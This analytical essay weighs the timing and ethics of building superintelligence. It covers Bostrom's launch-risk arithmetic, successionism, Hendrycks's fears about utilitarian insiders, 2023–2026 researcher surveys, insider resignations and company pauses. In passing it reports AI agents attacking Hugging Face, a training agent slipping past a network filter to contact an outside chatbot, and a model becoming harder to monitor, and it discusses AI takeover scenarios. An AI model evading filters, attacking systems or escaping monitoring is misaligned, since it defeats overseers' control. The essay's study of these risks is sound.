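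His simplest calculation compares launching at once with never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%. With 1,000 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 96%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, giving people 60 in total, the limit would be 33%.

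The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In his basic model, each year of waiting means more people die before the launch, but it lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone. If research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under his formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%.

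This model makes waiting look worse than it is. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but people mostly die when they are old. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.7% of humanity. With that rate in his formula, the acceptable risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%, and the wait when the risk starts at 20% grows from eight months to more than eleven years.

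Counting lives gives a similar answer. A year's delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths, and only if superintelligence would have prevented nearly every death from its first day. Bostrom himself notes that new medicines have to pass long trials and then reach people around the world. Even if the delay did lead to 62 million deaths, it would save more lives than that if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would save 83 million expected lives, which is enough to justify the delay, but cutting it from 1% to 0.9% would save only 8.3 million.

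In his fuller models, Bostrom gives less weight to years in the distant future, because few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die at once. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In most versions, the best course is to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground, give governments a pretext for tyranny or become a permanent ban. He says that none of this is a policy recommendation.

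### What the sums leave out

Both sums leave out the people who would live later. Anyone who counts the 10 million billion future people in Bostrom's earlier estimate will accept a much longer wait, but not an endless one, since other dangers could end humanity in the meantime. If advanced AI would remove the 3% risk this century that Toby Ord assigns to engineered pandemics, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by about 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is less than a twentieth of the cut required when only people now alive are counted. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole. It also found that selfish builders would accept a higher risk, so they might respond to safer methods by launching sooner.

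An average also hides a conflict between the young and the old. A ten-year-old in a rich country has perhaps a one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying in the next year, while an 80-year-old has about a one-in-twenty chance. A year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be well worth it for the child but not for the 80-year-old. Bostrom recognises this conflict and suggests that giving priority to the worst off, who include the old, the sick and the poor, favours an earlier launch. This is the most compassionate part of his argument. But an earlier launch would expose healthy children to danger for the sake of people who have already had long lives, and reasonable people disagree about whether that is fair.

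Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom considers what would be good for people but neglects what they want. He expects that an ordinary person, asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would not say 95%, or even 1%. He also finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. In the surgery comparison, the patient chooses the operation, but going ahead with AI would be like one surgeon operating on everybody at once, including those who had refused.

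Häggström also suspects that Bostrom has left himself a way to disown the conclusions, by saying that they belong to a viewpoint he was merely exploring. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong made the same complaint and predicted that people would quote the surgery metaphor without the qualifications. The reply, apparently Bostrom's own, was that he would not endorse this viewpoint all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a builder who cites the 97% figure to justify a launch is claiming more than Bostrom does.

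Decker goes further in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that because we are all going to die anyway, extinction would only change when we die. He thinks death is bad only for the living who fear it, and that most people would gladly accept some risk of dying in exchange for immortality. Häggström expects them to refuse, but neither offers evidence of what people would choose.

The reshuffling argument would excuse murder, since every murder only changes the date of a death. It also undermines his own case for AI, because if the timing of death hardly matters, neither does the chance that AI might let people die later. His case depends on extra years of life being valuable, and extinction would take those years from everyone at once.

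Decker makes a better point when he argues that we can't object to every act that endangers other people, since even driving to work might kill someone. He concludes that only the numbers are left to discuss. But we also ask who gains from a risk and whether those exposed to it could refuse. Hansson's fair exchange of risks, for instance, would let people drive to work without letting a company risk everyone's life.

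The case against delay is strongest where people would learn nothing by waiting. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* adds that an AI that could design a new virus might also design a vaccine against it. Both arguments are good reasons to oppose an indefinite ban, but weaker reasons to oppose a pause with a definite purpose, which Bostrom's own calculations often support.

### Successionism

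Everyone who argues that delay kills wants human beings to survive, but successionists do not insist on it. Effective accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, and KBIA describes most of their hopes in human terms, such as better medicine and higher living standards. People often associate them with successionists, but wanting faster AI for these reasons does not make someone a successionist.

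Hendrycks's essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) collects remarks by well-known people who seem to hold the view. Larry Page, a founder of Google, reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" and, in an argument with Elon Musk, said that AI should replace us. The quotation may not be Page's exact wording, because it appears to be the physicist Max Tegmark's summary of a conversation at a party. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn, has said that "we should not resist succession". Asked about human extinction, he replied that it would be OK if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. A person could accept that conditional statement while doubting that we are holding the universe back.

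Successionists have a serious argument. Most of us don't think parents are wronged when their children outlive and surpass them. If machines could one day think and feel more deeply than we do, insisting that the future belong to beings with our biology might be mere prejudice. Successionists can add that humanity will change beyond recognition over a million years in any case.

Children can usually succeed their parents without killing them, which weakens the successionist comparison of AI to humanity's children. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, reply that people can care about other minds without accepting human extinction. They are not hostile to artificial minds as such, and Bostrom observes that they seem to favour building a superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. A future with room for both humans and artificial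 minds would preserve nearly everything attractive about successionism.

An AI that replaced us might also not be a worthy heir. If it escaped its makers' control, it would pursue whatever goals it had, which might not include anyone's happiness, and it might feel nothing. People who hope for flourishing machine minds therefore, like everyone else, need researchers to solve the problem of controlling AI and have reason to give them time.

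Some successionists say instead that succession is inevitable. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, has written that we should follow the "will of the universe". The universe has no will, and if it did, we would still have to ask whether that will was good. Evolution has produced many things we rightly resist, including smallpox. It is also unclear why anyone would need to hasten succession if it were inevitable.

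On the equivalence view of extinction, a peaceful succession in which everyone freely chose to leave the world to machines would not necessarily be wrong. A builder who risks killing people now alive can't use that defence, because each of those people has an objection to being killed that does not depend on how wonderful the machines would be.

### Hendrycks on compassion for machines

Hendrycks considers utilitarians more dangerous than successionists like Sutton, because utilitarians sound kind. He criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that people should produce the greatest possible sum of happiness minus suffering, counting every being's experience equally. If machines one day become conscious, they could vastly outnumber us, and each might get more pleasure from a unit of energy than a person does. A total utilitarian would then want most of the universe's resources to go to machines.

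Robert Nozick had already imagined a "utility monster" that enjoys resources so much more than anybody else that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Carl Shulman and Bostrom called such beings "super-beneficiaries" and described a compromise that gives them 99.99% of resources and humans the remaining 0.01%. Hendrycks thinks this compromise shows where utilitarians' priorities lie. But a utilitarian who could guarantee humanity's survival by giving up a ten-thousandth of all resources would have very little reason to refuse.

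Hendrycks answers that nobody can control the future so precisely. In his main example, the public votes to keep humans in charge of society. A utilitarian who thinks this decision will waste most of the future's potential might release an AI that takes control, and accept some risk of human extinction.

Suppose keeping humans in charge would lead to a future worth 90 units of happiness, and handing control to AI would lead to one worth 100, with a 20% chance that the AI kills us all. If the machines would flourish whether or not we survived, a total utilitarian would hand over control. But if an AI that killed us would probably leave a universe without happiness, handing over control has an expected value of only 80, and the same utilitarian would keep humans in charge. The danger that Hendrycks describes is therefore greatest among people who are confident that any powerful AI will be happy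 and good.

His evidence that such people are common is thin. He writes that a large fraction of those involved in AI development are utilitarians or lean strongly that way, but he cites no survey. The figures he gives are personal estimates by Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher. Critch thinks that roughly one AI professional in ten would accept the end of humanity in the belief that machines will be better than us morally, and that another one in twenty would accept it because machines will be fitter to survive. Even if the first figure is right, someone can think machines will be morally superior without being a utilitarian.

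The rest is mostly about personal ties. Dario Amodei once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two central organisations of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works there. Amanda Askell, who leads work on the character of Anthropic's models, was once married to another of the movement's founders. These ties show that effective altruism has been influential at Anthropic, but not that any of these people would risk humanity for the sake of happy machines, and Hendrycks acknowledges that perhaps none of them would.

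Hendrycks also quotes people who would trust AI with power. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson has written that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, though, as Hendrycks acknowledges, he was comparing AI with a single human dictator. These ideas do exist near the industry and should not be ignored. Hendrycks suggests that people with more extreme views keep quiet, and mentions an xAI employee who left the company over his posts about AI. He may be right, but then we don't know how many such people there are and can't assume there are many.

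Effective altruists who read the essay replied that their movement is almost obsessed with preventing extinction. They also objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, without arguing that it is false. Slave owners would have disliked those conclusions too, they said, and that was no reason to doubt impartiality. Hendrycks could answer that an appalling conclusion is often good evidence against a theory. But that answer holds only if the judgement that the conclusion is appalling is better founded than the theory, and people's judgements about who matters have often favoured themselves.

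His alternative, "Eigenism", has a similar problem. It weights our concern for others by how closely connected we are to them, which explains why parents may put their own children first. But, as one reader pointed out, people may also feel more connected to their own sex, race or nation. An American engineer who followed the theory might give little weight to the billions of strangers her work endangered, although they are the people who most need her restraint.

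A person can reject the conclusion and still believe that everyone's life matters equally, including the lives of machines if they are conscious. She can deny both that we have a duty to create as many happy beings as we can and that anyone may kill existing people to make room for new ones. Those two denials are enough to block the argument, and neither requires her to care more about her neighbours than about strangers. Total utilitarians would reject both denials, but they would need to argue for a duty to create happy beings separately from the claim that everyone counts equally.

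"Compassion" is also a misleading name for the motive that Hendrycks fears. A blissful machine that nobody has built is neither suffering nor in danger, so wanting to build one may be generous, but it isn't compassionate. Compassion would apply to conscious machines that were already suffering, but as a reason to stop mistreating them or to avoid building such machines, not to give them the universe. It would also apply to the people whom a reckless launch might kill.

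Hendrycks wants the American government to block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" once AI can do more of the research itself. He is right that a small group shouldn't gamble with everyone's future. But a government that screened engineers for their moral philosophy could easily exclude people for other beliefs, and the dangerous engineers could lie. Rules about what a laboratory may release would restrain utilitarians, successionists and people who only want to be rich, without anyone having to tell them apart.

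## What AI researchers believe, say and do, 2023 to 2026

Dan Hendrycks suggested that many AI developers lean towards utilitarianism, but he cited no survey. Others have surveyed AI researchers about the field's dangers, how fast it should move and who should be responsible for the results. The answers appear to conflict. In a 2023 survey, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable. In a 2024 survey, 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

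### When researchers have to give a number

AI Impacts, a research group in California, ran the first of these surveys from 5 to 24 October 2023. It had put very similar questions to 738 researchers in the summer of 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals during the previous year. Each participant answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. The basic version asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The last set a limit of 100 years, according to *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy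 Humanity* (Felton, 2024).

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The second median was twice as high as the first. It should have been no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could destroy us. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves. Mentioning loss of control probably helped the second group imagine how the disaster would happen.

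In the same survey, wording affected answers about timing even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. Answers this sensitive to wording can't measure the risk of extinction, but they do show that many researchers take it seriously. Even among those who thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

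Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questionnaire and declined to take part. He complained in the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that for some of them people had to assume machines would one day surpass humans at everything. That is a fair objection to the question about the long-run effects of such machines. But the basic extinction question did not include the assumption, and its median answer was the same 5%.

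AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven answered. Grace and her colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't. If many of them shared Dietterich's irritation, the survey overstates researchers' concern.

### When researchers choose the subject

A team at University College London surveyed AI researchers from 20 June to 22 July 2024, inviting 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysing 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers to an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The question did not mention extinction, and 3.4% of the 3,718 people who answered it wrote about existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and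 jobs (7.1%).

No single worry was common by this count, partly because the team sorted the answers into 51 categories. It placed another 4% under "alignment and control", which means making AI do what people want. Most accounts of how AI might cause extinction begin with a failure to do this. If no answer fell into both categories, they total 7.4%, slightly more than jobs. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", though she still thinks such fears are a small part of researchers' concerns.

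The question was also about a researcher's single greatest worry, which is different from a probability. Suppose a researcher thinks AI is certain to spread misinformation and has a 5% chance of causing extinction. She might well name misinformation because she sees it every day, and her answers would fit both surveys. Her choice looks strange when measured by expected deaths, since a 5% chance of extinction implies more than 400 million. Perhaps she doesn't quite believe her own number or, like most people, worries more about what is already happening.

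O'Donovan and his colleagues recommend that policymakers and researchers work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Their results describe researchers' priorities in mid-2024 well. But we can't learn which dangers are real by counting researchers' worries or averaging their guesses.

Researchers answer differently again when they choose from a short list of options. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 37.9% chose misuse by people as the greatest risk of the next ten years, 28.2% chose effects on society such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose misaligned AI, which pursues goals its designers did not intend. The share who chose misaligned AI is five times the share who wrote about alignment and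 control in a free-text answer in 2024, though events since then may also have raised concern.

### How fast researchers want AI to advance

A researcher can expect a real chance of disaster and still not want AI progress to slow down. In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Respondents were to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so a fear of falling behind rivals can't explain why most did not choose a slowdown. But 70% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research.

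In the London survey, about four in ten respondents disagreed that people should develop AI as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). Those who disagreed could still be happy with the present speed, since they rejected only the greatest possible one.

About half of the London respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across most mental tasks, was inevitable. They were much more likely than the other respondents to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name alignment or extinction as their main worry (5% against 1%). The people who wanted speed may not be the same people who had these worries. Someone who thinks AGI will arrive whatever they do has less reason to hold back. It is also possible that people who want to build AGI believe it is inevitable because that belief is convenient.

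Opinion may have changed by October 2026. In the Cybernews survey, 39.2% wanted to slow the most advanced AI, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. The first two groups total 54.9%. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported this as more than half in favour of "slowing or stopping", though Playtech describes the pause option as a temporary suspension.

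That figure deserves little weight by itself. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and this sample was probably not random. Cybernews also asked its questions a few weeks after a series of alarming incidents and a famous resignation. The respondents do not seem to have been much more pessimistic than those of 2023. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In 2023, 41% had given at least that chance to extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. If opinion about the pace did shift, researchers may have become less confident that the companies could handle the risk, but the questions differed too much to be sure.

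### Who researchers think should act

Two-thirds of the London respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. This surprised O'Donovan and his colleagues, who had expected more researchers to pass responsibility on to users. Agreeing with the statement is close to saying that builders owe more than other people do, but it doesn't commit a researcher to restraint, because an engineer can accept blame for the effects of her work and carry on with it.

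*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, and they also gave developers of general-purpose AI a very large share of the responsibility. They thought that users and the affected public were highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks, but at most moderately responsible for dealing with them. They rated developers as only moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Economists call it moral hazard when the people who decide how much risk to take suffer only part of the harm. Extinction is only a partial exception, because a developer would die too but would also be endangering 8 billion other people.

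The experts also put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at about 12% if they took practical, cost-effective measures. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so these figures are not comparable with estimates of extinction. If the experts are roughly right, careful work alone would not be enough, because more than half of the risk would remain.

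The experts also held governments and regulators responsible, so each side can wait for the other to act. One expert wrote that protecting the public "ultimately falls on" governments, while another said they could not overstate how much more responsible the "upstream" actors were.

### Why people leave, stay and speak

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023, aged 75. He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. He said that part of him regretted his life's work, but that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", the replaceability argument that somebody else would have done it if he had not.

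Hinton left to warn people, as James Franck's committee had thought scientists with special knowledge must do. He was famous and near the end of his career, so he had less to lose by leaving than most people would. Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, because his shares in the company had not yet vested, according to NDTV.

Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports his claim that many colleagues privately feared that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Part of his reason was the fear that anyone who expected to be killed would feel. But his accusation that the companies were gambling with "our lives" is also about consent. That complaint would be fair even if the gamble succeeded, just as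 the family in Olle Häggström's taxi could complain after a safe landing.

Evan Hubinger agreed with much of this and stayed at Anthropic. He wrote that he and other researchers "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", but added that the risk from present models was low. Newspapers gave far more attention to his estimate of the chance of extinction, which was more than 10%, than to his remark about present models. The two are compatible because he fears what the companies will build next. That makes it reasonable for him to keep working on safety, but it also gives him a strong reason to oppose building those systems if safety research isn't ready.

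Other insiders were divided in the same way. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed with Coxon and said many researchers thought their own work could "kill everyone on the planet". Jonathan Richard Schwarz left DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, called the current pace "frankly terrifying" but thought no single company or country could solve the problem alone.

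Rosie Campbell left OpenAI in 2024 for a more practical reason. She found that the company was becoming more closed and the technology's direction harder to influence, according to *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, a Turkish account of insiders' warnings published by Yeni Akit. She seems to have judged staying by whether it did any good, as people who stay usually do. One insider interviewed by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, stays because he thinks his work lowers the risk.

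He may well be right. A researcher who lowers the risk of extinction by even a thousandth of a percentage point saves 83,000 lives in expectation, and hardly any other career could do as much. But safety work can also lead a company to release models faster. If it halves the chance that each new model causes a disaster, from 1% to 0.5%, and the company feels confident enough to release three models in a year instead of one, the risk for the year rises from 1% to about 1.5%. Someone who stays to be useful therefore needs to know how the company responds to having safer models, as well as whether her research is good.

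Usefulness is also the easiest of these reasons to abuse. According to Yeni Akit, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo says senior people at the laboratories see themselves as the good side and believe that stopping would make matters worse. At most one company can be the safest, but each has a reason to think it is.

Few of these people speak of compassion. Their public reasons are mostly fear, consent and usefulness, and none of them mentions the happiness of future machines, the motive that Hendrycks worries about. They may still feel compassion. A firefighter explaining why she entered a building will probably talk about the fire, and Turner's remark is plainly about other people's deaths. But their arguments don't depend on compassion, because a reader who feels nothing for strangers can still object to somebody else gambling with his life.

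Compassion appears more openly among the reasons for continuing to build AI. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, describes the leading laboratories as running a race blindfolded, and says we can only guess whether it will end in a cure for cancer, the loss of all jobs or everyone's death. A researcher who wants to help cancer patients could agree with him and keep working, but she would still have to justify taking that risk on behalf of people who have not agreed to it.

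### What the companies promised and what they did

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy and promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened this promise. Under it, Anthropic would pause for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The change has some justification, because a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a more reckless one, and withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping one it expects to break. But the new condition removes the promise when it is most needed, since companies are most tempted to cut corners when they are level with one another. If three level companies all followed this policy, none would ever pause, even if all three wanted to. A pledge that takes effect once enough others have signed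 would avoid this problem, because no company has to be ahead for it to begin.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work later that year, even though a delay of weeks is a real sacrifice in the race between AI companies. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

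OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful public model, on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in a training run slipped past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause on all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. At the end of the month it dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. ITPro's *AI risk decoded* explains that the model had become harder to monitor. Abandoning a finished product for that reason is a clear and expensive case of restraint.

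In 1974 biologists stopped their experiments because they feared an accident, and Paul Berg's group asked everyone in the field to stop together. The AI companies stopped after accidents had already happened, and each decided for itself when it was safe to start again.

Dario Amodei proposed something closer to that on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title recalled that of a public letter from July, *Pacing the Frontier*. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Amodei warned AI might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. According to TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), he was most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. He called for independent evaluators inside the companies, industry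 coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to independent evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

Evaluators can make the work more careful by finding and reporting dangers, but their presence doesn't slow it down. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay appeared. The release didn't break a promise, because Amodei had offered to slow down only alongside others, but a reader who saw only the headlines could easily have expected Anthropic to slow down on its own.

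OpenAI's statements show the same tension. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who grasps the stakes (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On the same day, the company repeated its aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Three weeks later, Pachocki, Hinton, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and 19 others warned in a paper that losing control of such systems could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. According to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, they asked governments to make companies report how far they have automated their research, to station inspectors inside them, and to create a way to cut back or suspend work that fails safety standards. In mid-October, Perrigo's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026) described a report on how companies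 such as OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers.

This is not necessarily hypocrisy, because in an assurance problem a company can sincerely want everyone to stop and sensibly refuse to stop alone. Yeni Akit reports that the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objects to the companies' treating the matter as purely one of coordination, because they could stop on their own if they wished. He is right that they could, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading company can give something up without waiting for its rivals. It is less clear whether a complete stop by one company would make anyone safer. But it is fair to expect a company that calls for binding rules to support specific ones, and to do alone whatever requires little sacrifice.

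### Conscience and incentives

Pope Leo XIV has appealed to AI developers as well as governments. In a November 2025 message, he called on developers to make moral discernment a fundamental part of their work and to design systems that show justice, solidarity and reverence for life. He appealed to them again in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of moral teaching, so Catholic doctrine about work and responsibility now addresses AI developers.

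The Pope's 2025 message rejects a division of labour in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for its uses. O'Donovan and his colleagues found traces of that division in their survey. The message is closer to Heather Douglas's view that many choices with public consequences are too deep in technical work for outsiders to notice. Its call for solidarity and reverence for life also resembles what the Dalai Lama asked of scientists in 2005. Neither man gives engineers a rule for deciding when to stop, so a developer who tried to follow the Pope's advice could still conclude that reverence for life required her to cure diseases faster.

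Her conclusion would also depend on her judgement, which is less of a protection than it seems if incentives distort it. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has admitted that incentives do distort the judgement of people who develop AI, and his admission is credible because it doesn't help his company. Someone whose salary, shares and friendships all depend on a project will tend to overrate its benefits and her own usefulness to it, and she can do this sincerely.

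Independent evaluators could partly correct for this, as long as the companies don't choose them, pay them and decide what they may publish. Olah's admission also affects how much we should trust the insiders' more comforting beliefs, because an employee who says his work reduces the risk knows more about that work than outsiders do but also has a motive to believe what he says.

### Suspicion of the warnings, and the argument from China

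Some critics think that incentives distort the warnings as well. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company wanted rules that it could afford to follow and smaller competitors could not. Talk of extinction may also work as advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful.

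The suspicion fits some of the facts of 2026 poorly, though it is reasonable when a company loses nothing by giving a warning. A company gains little by shelving a finished model, and Coxon had no company to promote when he resigned. Hinton had left Google three years earlier. Yeni Akit reports that Anthropic planned to tell potential investors that advanced AI might create "catastrophic or existential risks" for humanity. That is weak evidence either way, because companies routinely list every danger they can think of to avoid lawsuits. Even a self-interested warning may be true. If Sacks's accusation is correct, it would be a reason to write rules that small companies can also follow.

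Other sceptics accept that the speakers are sincere. Daryl Flack, a security consultant, told ITPro that people present some of the more dramatic claims as established when they are not. He added that a demonstration under controlled conditions doesn't prove that AI systems are about to escape human control at scale. Franzen worries more that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others than that AI will kill everyone. Most of the researchers in the London survey would probably have agreed with him.

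The American government's main objection to a slowdown is that China would gain an advantage. Interfax reports that President Trump opposes one for this reason, and in late September he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". The fear has some basis, because if a powerful AI can be controlled, a rival government that has it first could do great harm with it. But this supports going faster only if speed doesn't make a loss of control much more likely. It is also a better objection to the United States stopping alone than to an agreement that China would join.

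It doesn't seem to have persuaded most Americans. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, and 45% were worried about losing the technological race to other countries. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which, when asked to choose, 73% picked safe, responsible development and 23% picked staying ahead of the rest of the world.

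As with the researchers, the size of the majority depends on the wording of the question. In a Data for Progress poll, 68% of likely voters supported and 25% opposed a bill that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had written safety rules, and would ban superintelligence altogether. Reuters/Ipsos asked only whether slowing AI development would be good or bad, and 55% said good, 13% said bad, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Such polls make it hard for a company to claim that the public has tacitly agreed to the risk, though they cover only one country and are not the informed democratic consent that Häggström asks for.

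Axios describes an AI race that the companies believe they can't safely slow by themselves, so they ask governments and rivals to impose restraint. The US government answers that it can't slow down because of China. Each names someone else who would have to move first, and officials in Beijing could say the same about Washington.
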